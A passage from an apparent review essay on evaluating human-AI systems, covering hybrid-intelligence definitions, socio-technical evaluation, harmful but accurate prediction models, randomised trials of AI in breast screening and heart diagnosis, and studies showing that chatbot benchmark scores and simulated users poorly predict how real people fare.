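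These examples show why Natarajan and colleagues describe the two kinds of system as nested. Identifying drug interactions is a fairly well-defined problem, so AI can handle it with some human correction. Medical diagnosis in general is much less well defined and needs a person in charge, who can use the interaction checker as a tool. Accuracy is a reasonable test of the checker, but it doesn't measure whether the physician makes better decisions with it, so the hospital needs both kinds of score.

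Natarajan and colleagues argue from examples rather than experiments, and some of their classifications are debatable. They classify fraud detection as automation, although people confirm the transactions that the AI flags. If nothing happens until a person confirms, Baum and Laux's terminology makes that person a "gate", even if the confirmation is routine. The person decides what happens to the flagged transactions, although the AI determines which ones anyone reviews. Baum and Laux add that someone who has to approve every output may still do so without exercising judgement.

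The table compares the approaches as their supporters intend them to work.

| | Human-in-the-loop machine learning | AI-in-the-loop | Hybrid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A better model | Better human decisions | Results that neither side could reach alone |
| Role of the person | Teacher, who labels, ranks, demonstrates or corrects | Decision-maker, who takes advice | Partner in the task, who also teaches and learns |
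| When the person is needed | While developers build or update the model | At every decision | Throughout the joint work |
| Who decides | The model, on each test case | The person | Either or both, depending on how they divide the task |
| What is scored | The model's outputs against labels | Decisions and their outcomes, with and without the AI | The joint result against each side alone, and what each side learns |
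| What counts as failure | Human input does not improve the model | Decisions are no better than without the AI | One side would have done as well alone, or one side does not learn |

A single system can move between these columns. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the AI's autonomy as a continuum along which a system may shift as conditions change. For example, a navigation program might choose the route on an ordinary day but only offer the driver options when a road has flooded.

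### Does each side have to learn?

Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, object that the learning condition excludes most systems that combine human and machine intelligence. Their example is Teachable Machine, a Google tool that lets anyone train a classifier by giving it examples, checking its output and adding more. The classifier learns, but they say the user learns nothing new by teaching it.

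Under their own definition, a system is hybrid if it uses both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life. A cat classifier qualifies because people collected its data and designed the model. The definition requires neither learning nor superior results. They conclude that all AI systems are hybrid except "self-sufficient" ones, which need no human help in development or use. In 2020 they could not find any of those. They hope this broad definition will make developers think about people at every stage.

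One scale classifies systems by how closely the human and machine parts depend on each other and which part dominates. Crayons, the program that learns from a user's brushstrokes, falls near the middle because each part strongly influences the other, but on the human-led side because the user controls the training.

This definition is a useful reminder that people contribute to almost every AI system, but it is too broad to guide what to score. Under it, the experiment in which people made an AI worse at spotting fake hotel reviews is just as hybrid as the one in which people and AI together classified birds better than either did alone.

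The objection about Teachable Machine is narrower and harder to settle. In *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration*, Dellermann, Calma and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same definition as the 2019 paper, yet they list Teachable Machine among seven applications of hybrid intelligence. They may be applying the condition loosely, since they also allow for people who train image classifiers without taking part in the final task. Or they may count what the user learns about the classifier as meeting the condition. Prakash and Mathewson's account of Crayons gives this second reading some support, because user studies of Crayons found that the program's output influenced what people painted next. Users who discover where a classifier fails become better at teaching it, though not necessarily better at classifying images themselves.

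Very few systems qualify if all the conditions apply strictly. In *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence* (2021), Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues, including Dellermann, applied them to projects in which volunteers help with research. In the most common arrangement, developers trained a model on the volunteers' answers afterwards, as in Galaxy Zoo, where people classify pictures of galaxies. This teaches the AI but not the volunteers. Other projects gave volunteers a model to help them, but it did not learn from their work.

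Rafner and colleagues knew of only one project that met all three conditions, iNaturalist, where people record and identify wildlife. A model suggests the species in a photograph, users make identifications, and developers periodically retrain the model on them. Rafner and colleagues sorted projects by how information flows between people and the model. This method can show that each has a chance to learn from the other, but not that their joint identifications are better than either's alone.

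They also warn that more mutual learning is not always better. A model that learns quickly from one volunteer may end up agreeing with that person about everything, which would make it useless as a second opinion.

Experiments have rarely tested the learning condition fairly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of 74 studies comparing people, AI and the two together let any participants see the correct answers as they worked. Without those answers, participants had little chance to learn when to overrule the AI.

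### A definition, a goal or a finding?

If superior results are part of the definition, the claim that hybrid intelligence outperforms people and AI working separately would be true whatever the experiments showed, because a system that fell short would not count as hybrid. A hospital could not say whether it had a hybrid system until it had compared the joint results with those of its doctors and its AI working separately. Baum and Laux avoid this problem because they define the term by how a person forms a judgement. Their surgeon with an augmented-reality overlay would still be an example if the overlay made her operate worse.

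Dellermann and colleagues define hybrid intelligence by its results, but they also write that the concept "aims at" using complementary strengths. Treating superior results as a goal makes more sense than making them part of the definition, because a team can then try to build a hybrid system, fail and report the failure. If the team succeeds, its finding applies to one task, one group of people and one version of a model.

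Researchers disagree about whether the terms have a settled definition. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) calls Dellermann and colleagues' wording "the established definition", while *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the terms as fluid and says there is no consensus.

Outperforming both the person and the AI working alone is not a sufficient goal for a joint system. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a system can do this and still perform badly. If a person is right 40% of the time, an AI 45% and the two together 50%, the joint system meets the standard but is wrong half the time. The standard also ignores the size of the gain and the resources it requires, so an improvement of half a percentage point counts as a success even if each decision takes twice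 as long. Little is known about whether such gains last when the model is updated or people change how they use it, so a hospital that has found one would have to keep checking for it.

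## The case for judging the whole work setting by its effects

When a hospital buys an AI tool, its staff have to open the program, read its output and decide what to do about it, which takes time from other tasks. People who take a socio-technical view therefore treat the tool as a change to an existing way of working, and judge it by what happens to the patients. A joint score can miss much of this, because it covers only the cases that a person and the AI work on together. It leaves out patients whose doctor never opened the program, and those who waited longer because their doctor was following up its false alarms.

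### Coal mines and joint optimisation

The idea comes from British coal mining. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, traces it in *Sociotechnical systems* to a 1951 paper by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London. They documented how mechanised "longwall" mining broke up the small teams that had run their own work underground. As Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, the new method gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate everyone. But when Bamforth, a former miner, revisited his old colliery, he found that the men in one seam had returned to self-managing groups while using more machinery than such groups had used before. Productivity was high and few men missed work. The machinery evidently did not dictate how people organised themselves around it.

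In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall coal faces at neighbouring pits that used the same cutting technology. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men rotated between tasks, shared their pay equally and organised the work themselves.

| | Separate groups | One self-managing team |
|---|---|---|
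| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Working time lost to interruptions and extra work | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks of work without losing a day's cut of coal | 12 | 65 |

Much of the lost time came from work that one group made for another. Management paid the men who cut the coal by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some of it for the next group to dig out. The next group did not object, because it was paid for the extra work. In the self-managing team, any mess would have left everyone worse off, so the men avoided making one.

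Trist and colleagues acknowledge that with one face of each kind they could establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The pay system also differed between the faces, so it may explain a good part of the gap. Their second comparison was between two self-managing teams in the same pit, with the same equipment and pay agreement. The team whose members changed tasks more freely extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, and its members missed 8% of shifts, compared with 10% in the other team. The organisation of the work therefore seems to have some effect apart from pay, though a much smaller one than the first comparison might suggest.

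Trist's colleague Fred Emery called the goal of such redesign joint optimisation. Designers should choose the technology and the organisation of the work together, because optimising either one separately makes the whole perform worse. A hospital that bought the most accurate model available and then fitted its radiologists' work around it would ignore this advice. Trist also counted job satisfaction as an outcome alongside economic performance, so an evaluation should also cover workers' interests.

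### Leaving the court out of the model

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) applied socio-technical theory to machine learning, in response to researchers who tried to make algorithms fair by building a mathematical definition of fairness into the model. Its main example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court and gives the judge a score before she decides on bail. The court's decision to release or detain someone is what has to be fair, and it depends on more than the score, because judges may follow the scores, ignore them or depart from them in biased ways.

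Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 out of every 100 defendants in each of two ethnic groups. Judges who always followed it would detain both groups at the same rate. But if judges release half of the flagged defendants in one group and only a tenth of those in the other, they will detain 10 out of every 100 defendants in the first group and 18 out of every 100 in the second. The tool would still pass a test that compares how often it flags each group.

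Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, because the evaluation covers the model and leaves out the people who act on its output. They warn of four related mistakes. Developers may move a tool to a setting where its assumptions do not hold, even from one court to another. They may assume that a formula can settle what fairness means, although people disagree about it and their views change. They may overlook how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. They may also fail to ask whether the problem needs technology.

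A tool's effects on the people around it can be hard to foresee from its design. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and they began to fight over who could manage the scanners and who could interpret the results, a conflict that a test of image quality would not have detected.

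Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model a whole court or hospital, and say that including everything would remove the benefit of simplifying. They ask designers to include at least one social element along with the technical one, and to state which parts of the system a claim of fairness covers. Testing a risk tool with real judges would be a start. Their argument rests on examples and earlier studies of technology, so it gives good reasons to look for these problems but no estimate of how common they are.

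### How an accurate model can harm patients

An evaluation that ignores what people do with a prediction can also miss physical harm. Doctors often decide whom to treat with the help of models that estimate a patient's chance of some outcome, such as surviving six months. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that such a model can make patients worse off while continuing to look accurate.

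Suppose a hospital has always treated everyone with a certain disease. A new model predicts that 100 of its patients will do badly and 100 will do well. Of those predicted to do badly, 40 would survive with treatment and 20 without it. Of those predicted to do well, 80 would survive with treatment. The hospital decides to stop treating the patients with poor predictions, because the treatment is burdensome and most of them would die even with it.

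| | Everyone treated | Only patients with good predictions treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among the 100 predicted to do badly | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors among the 100 predicted to do well | 80 | 80 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| The model's AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

AUC, a common score for prediction models, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When the hospital treated everyone, there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The survivor had the more favorable prediction in 4,800 pairs and tied in 4,000, so the AUC was (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. After the change, there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which makes 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the more favorable prediction in 6,400 and ties in 3,200, so the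 AUC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000, or 0.80.

Withholding treatment led to twenty more deaths. These deaths made the model's predictions of poor outcomes come true more often, which raised its AUC. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

The example also works in reverse. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody, with 20 survivors in one group and 80 in the other, and then used the model to find and treat the patients most in need. Twenty more of them would survive, but the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.71. If the hospital withdrew the model because the AUC fell, it would end a policy that saved lives.

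In a more realistic case, van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It treats only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who benefit least. Doctors already use predictions similarly for small cell lung cancer, where a score helps them avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile.

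Another common check is calibration, meaning whether outcomes occur as often as predicted. The model in the worked example would fail this check, because it gave the untreated patients a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But a model that doctors used to save people would also fail, since more patients would survive than predicted. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model that stays perfectly calibrated before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes in the setting they analyse. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it had no effect. Whether more or fewer patients survive than predicted is a useful clue to whether the model helped or harmed them, but in a real hospital the mix of patients or the other treatments may have changed at the same time.

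The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the problem can also arise with ordinary treatments. Even when treatment helped patients on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Accuracy therefore cannot rule out harm, although the simulations do not show how often hospitals cause harm this way. To test whether a particular model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

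### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial also compared outcomes for people under two ways of working, though it randomised women rather than caregivers. Its software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

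Detecting more cancers is not always good for the women screened, because some tumours would never have caused harm and finding them leads to needless treatment. The expert panel thought most of the extra detections were probably beneficial, since they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was more demanding. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

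In the latest results, Gommers and colleagues report 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with standard screening. These are rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, 12% lower with AI. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. Their data are reasonably consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so they met that target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

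There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI than without (75 compared with 89), and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these differences descriptively, so they are encouraging but not firm findings. The interval cancer rate is also a substitute for the outcome that matters most to the women, whether they die of breast cancer.

If screening under the new arrangement is at least about as safe and takes 44% less reading, a health service that is short of radiologists can use their time elsewhere. That is a reason to adopt the arrangement even without proof that it prevents interval cancers. A test of the software on stored mammograms could have estimated the saving, but it could not have shown what radiologists would miss when they worked this way. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

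### Two trials in primary care

AI has also helped primary care teams find patients with weak hearts. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial of software that checks electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs that the heart is pumping out too little of its blood with each beat. This condition may cause no symptoms at first. Researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to use the software or provide their usual care. The teams using the software diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams.

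That is about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Use of heart ultrasound, which can confirm the diagnosis, did not differ significantly between the groups, so the software may have helped doctors better choose which patients to send for a scan. The result was barely statistically significant, and a diagnosis helps a patient only if treatment follows. But the number of diagnoses is closer to what patients need than the software's accuracy on stored recordings.

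An AI-enabled stethoscope had also tested well in a study of 2,960 adults in four US health care networks, described in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*. It had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting a weak heart, and 98% of the people it cleared did not have the condition. The tool looked well suited to general practice, where a doctor can use a stethoscope in seconds but an ultrasound scan usually requires a referral.

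In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested AI stethoscopes in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 96 UK practices to receive the devices and training, while 109 continued as usual. The device recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms checked for a weak heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether practices with the device would diagnose more heart failure among all their registered patients, including those never examined with it.

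After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the practices with stethoscopes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those practices also did not diagnose more patients in the community before they became ill enough to go to hospital.

The device was used too rarely to change these totals much. In a year, 972 clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations, or about one a month each. Even if each examination was of a different patient, the device was used on only 1.8% of the 701,933 patients registered at their practices. If those examined had an average risk of heart failure, doubling the diagnoses among them would have raised the practices' total by less than 2%, too little for the trial to detect.

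Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that patients whom doctors examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure as those they did not examine with it, and about three times as likely to receive a new diagnosis of an irregular heart rhythm. These figures are less convincing than they sound because the trial's published protocol let clinicians choose when to use the stethoscope, and a doctor is more likely to use it when a patient is breathless. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences between patients, but not for everything that made the doctor suspect a heart problem.

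Two of the researchers told Medcalf why the stethoscope had not done more. They said that the algorithms had performed well, but that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps to appointments and did not connect well with the electronic records. A developer might reasonably object that the trial tested the doctors' willingness to use the device rather than the device itself. Patients do not benefit from an unused stethoscope either way, but the distinction matters for deciding what to do next, because more labelled heart recordings would not have removed the extra steps.

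A similar device did better in another setting. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of 31 randomised trials, includes one with 1,195 women in Nigerian hospitals, in which an AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding heart weakness related to pregnancy. The patients and the condition were different, so the comparison cannot show exactly why the results differed, but it gives hospitals a reason to be cautious about assuming that a tool will have the same effect everywhere.

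### The limits of field trials

Because chance decides who gets the new arrangement, a large randomised trial gives good evidence that the arrangement caused any difference in outcomes, but it usually cannot show which part was responsible. The Swedish trial, for example, introduced the software's marks on the images together with the new rule for second readings, so a hospital that wanted only the marks could not assume it would get the same benefit. Separating the effects would require more groups of women, each screened under a different version of the arrangement.

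The results also depend on what the new arrangement replaces. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, rather than two as in Sweden, there is less reading to save and there are different mistakes to correct. Of the 31 trials in the review of heart care, 27 took place in a single country, so there is little evidence about how well their results transfer.

Good results also don't always last. In the 1950s, a textile company in Ahmedabad, India, let groups of workers run groups of looms, with better results than anyone had expected. Trist reports that its automatic loom sheds kept both the method and their high performance. The non-automatic sheds gradually returned to the old way of working, as training lapsed and new managers arrived who knew little about the change. Researchers who measured output only in the first year would have missed this.

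A trial can alter the setting it is studying. Trist describes an experiment in an American coal mine in which a self-managing section improved productivity and safety. When the mine opened a second section, some inexperienced recruits got jobs there at the top rate of pay. Miners outside the experiment resented its privileges, the dispute split their union, and the researchers could not extend the method to the whole mine. Trist took this outcome as a warning about running classical experiments on the "moving ground" of a real workplace.

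Researchers also have to decide which effects to count, and people may disagree about the choice. Selbst and colleagues point out that a court that uses risk scores in sentencing may give more weight to keeping dangerous people locked up, and less to rehabilitation and the other purposes of punishment, because the scores measure risk. A field trial can create a similar bias. If the Swedish researchers had measured only reading time, an arrangement that missed more cancers could have looked like a success. The people served may want a say in which outcomes are measured.

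### Slow trials and newer models

Supporters of model scores have a strong practical objection to field trials, which take so long that they may test a model developers have already replaced. The first women joined the MASAI trial in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of its software, and the developer has since released version 2.1. In fields where new models appear every few months, a five-year trial could produce good evidence about a model that nobody uses any more.

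*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the two versions on past mammograms. The newer one gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so more of those cancers would go to two readers under the rule used in MASAI. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update brought no gain.

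So the newer version might do better in a trial, but its higher score does not show whether it would reduce interval cancers. The same article reports that several AI systems have reached similar AUCs on Norwegian screening data, between about 0.92 and 0.93. It suggests that the accuracy of AI working alone may be reaching a plateau, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine it with radiologists. If so, testing how AI and radiologists work together is becoming more useful than refining the model.

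How far a trial's result applies to a newer version of the tool depends on what caused that result. If doctors stopped using the AI stethoscope because it did not connect to their records, a more accurate version with the same fault would probably also go unused. If they had stopped because its warnings were often wrong, we could learn little from the result about a successor that was usually right. Trials that record how people use a tool, as well as what happens to patients, can help distinguish these cases.

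Researchers don't always have to wait for the final outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of MASAI, covering the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. This was enough to show that detection had not declined, but not quite enough to establish an improvement. Comparing outcomes before and after introducing a tool would be quicker still, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may change over the same period and that outcomes may already have been improving. A health service that plans to introduce a tool everywhere can avoid much of this problem by choosing at random which clinics receive it first, and can randomize again when a new version changes how staff work.

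## Do tests without real people predict results with them?

Two large experiments gave the same problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to people using those models. In both, the model's own score was a poor guide to how well people did with it. If benchmark scores did predict people's results, developers could skip most field trials and work on raising the scores.

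### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right kind of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants had to choose the right kind of care from five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and name all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The conditions they named were marked correct if they included at least one on the doctors' list.

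The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

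| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

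On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The four groups did about equally well at choosing care, with 43% of choices right overall, compared with 20% for guessing. The chatbots therefore produced no augmentation on either question, at least compared with people who could search the internet.

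Asking users for their opinion would not have revealed the problem, because participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What users left out and what they kept

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots named. Averaged over the three models, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. That is about 26 percentage points less often than the models did when tested alone. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers less often still, by at least another 34 points.

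To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

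The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Another recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Similar messages could get very different replies. Two participants whose scenario was a bleed around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, though only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

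Participants then had trouble judging the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Because the scoring did not penalize wrong conditions, someone who copied down everything the chatbot named would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as the participants were.

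This scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users, because a long list is more likely to include a correct condition than a short one. The question about care avoids this problem because everyone had to choose one option. The gap on that question was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. The models alone chose the wrong care in more than 40% of cases, so they would not have been safe to follow even with perfect communication.

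The participants were only acting out an illness. Real patients can describe sensations that a written scenario omits, and they have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would have done better or worse.

Developers often use questions from medical licensing exams to test models' medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a scenario's exam questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. Some of the scores were imprecise because they rested on few questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, but that can't explain differences of 60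 points across several cases.

### The same questions with and without a user

A licensing exam and a conversation about symptoms differ in many ways besides the presence of a user. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing models alone and with users on the same 396 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot based on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some tried each question themselves before opening the chat, while others went straight to it. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The published data include 7,336 conversations and, for each method of scoring the models alone, 50 answers from each model to each question.

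The usual method makes the model reply with a single letter. These scores differed from the accuracy of people using the models by 21 percentage points on average. Chang and colleagues then let the models reply freely, as chatbots do, and used GPT-4o to extract the answer from each reply. This reduced the average difference to 10 points, so about half of the benchmark's error came from the artificial answer format, which developers can fix without recruiting participants.

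The remaining error went in both directions. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, which is augmentation without synergy. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone. The gap shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried the question first, because users lowered the stronger model's results more. A company choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone might reasonably choose differently after seeing the joint results.

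*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) found a similar pattern with assistants that look up documents before answering. The accuracy gap between a medium-sized model and one almost nine times larger closed when people used them. People and models together also did significantly better than the models alone, so users do not always worsen a model's results.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores predicted which questions people would get right with the models' help. The correlation was about 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If joint accuracy had matched the model's accuracy, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with chance variation. Combining the human-alone and AI-alone scores raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63. So a team that knows how well people and the AI do separately still has to test them together.

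One reason is that people usually don't use a chatbot the way a benchmark does. Participants entered the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that it always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in the other 43%. Often the participant had asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number needed for a calculation.

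In most of these failures, the participant had no correct answer to accept. In the medical study, though, the chatbot had named a relevant condition in at least about half of the failures. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since a mathematics problem has one answer, which the user can copy, but when a chatbot suggests several illnesses, the patient must choose among them. A developer would need a different remedy in each case but could not tell which from the model's own score.

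Participants using a model sometimes found the right answer to questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time in the benchmark. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that the way the participant asked had helped. In others, the participant noticed the model's mistake, especially with Llama. Among people who answered first and then consulted the chatbot, 54% of wrong answers became right and only 10% of right answers became wrong.

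### Replacing the user with another model

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many developers test with a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. They told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, describe its symptoms in everyday language and use the chatbot's help.

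The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants, and chose the right care in 57.3%. They also behaved too much alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. If simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real participants did only about 2 or 3 points better. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relationship to the real ones.

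Chang and colleagues had more success with a simulated user built from GPT-4o, which they trained on the real conversations about 237 of their questions. They then tested how well it predicted people's accuracy on those of the other 159 questions that had enough real answers for a comparison. The table shows the correlation with people's accuracy on each question and the average error in percentage points.

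| Method of prediction | Correlation, people using GPT-4o | Error | Correlation, people using Llama | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Model alone, free reply | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Training the simulated user in *ChatBench* on real conversations raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. This does not contradict the medical study, whose simulated user had only instructions to follow. Before training, the one in *ChatBench* had a similar fault. It failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. The real conversations gave it examples of what people leave out and misunderstand, which an instruction to act like a layperson evidently did not.

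The trained simulator was tested on new questions, but the subject areas, the kind of participants and the two chatbots were the same as in its training data, which made the test easier. It might do much worse at predicting how patients would use a new medical chatbot. To train a simulator for that, developers would first have to record many patients using chatbots, which is much of the work they hoped to avoid.

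For people using Llama, one of the simpler methods in the table, scoring the model's free replies, predicted joint accuracy almost as well as the trained simulator did. Before training, the simulator correlated less with joint accuracy than the free-reply score did for both models. A developer without real conversations to train on may therefore get a better prediction by scoring free replies than by simulating a user.

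Later work has found similar faults in many other simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent serves a customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback than people did.

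*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate how often agents succeed with real ones. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with real users. On tasks where they succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with real users. Developers therefore can't correct the simulated scores by lowering them all by a fixed amount.

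Better simulators may be possible. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review, describes models trained on real conversations to write as users do. Assistants scored substantially lower when tested with these models, which fits the finding that simulators without such training are too easy to satisfy. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between the behavior of people and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and tried to narrow them by combining pairs of simulators that behaved differently. The review also reports that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups more faithfully than others. A product could therefore do well in a simulated test and still work poorly for people the simulator imitates badly.

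Simulated users are still useful for comparing systems under the same conditions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had language models and resident doctors interview the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns. The paper also found that multiple-choice scores substantially overstate how well models diagnose in conversation, and it recommends simulated interviews as a cheap step before costly studies with people.

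That recommendation is sensible as long as developers don't treat a pass as a substitute for the later study. A model that can't get the necessary facts from a cooperative simulated patient probably has a problem worth fixing, but one that passes may still fail with someone who is vague or distracted.

### Why developers still need model scores

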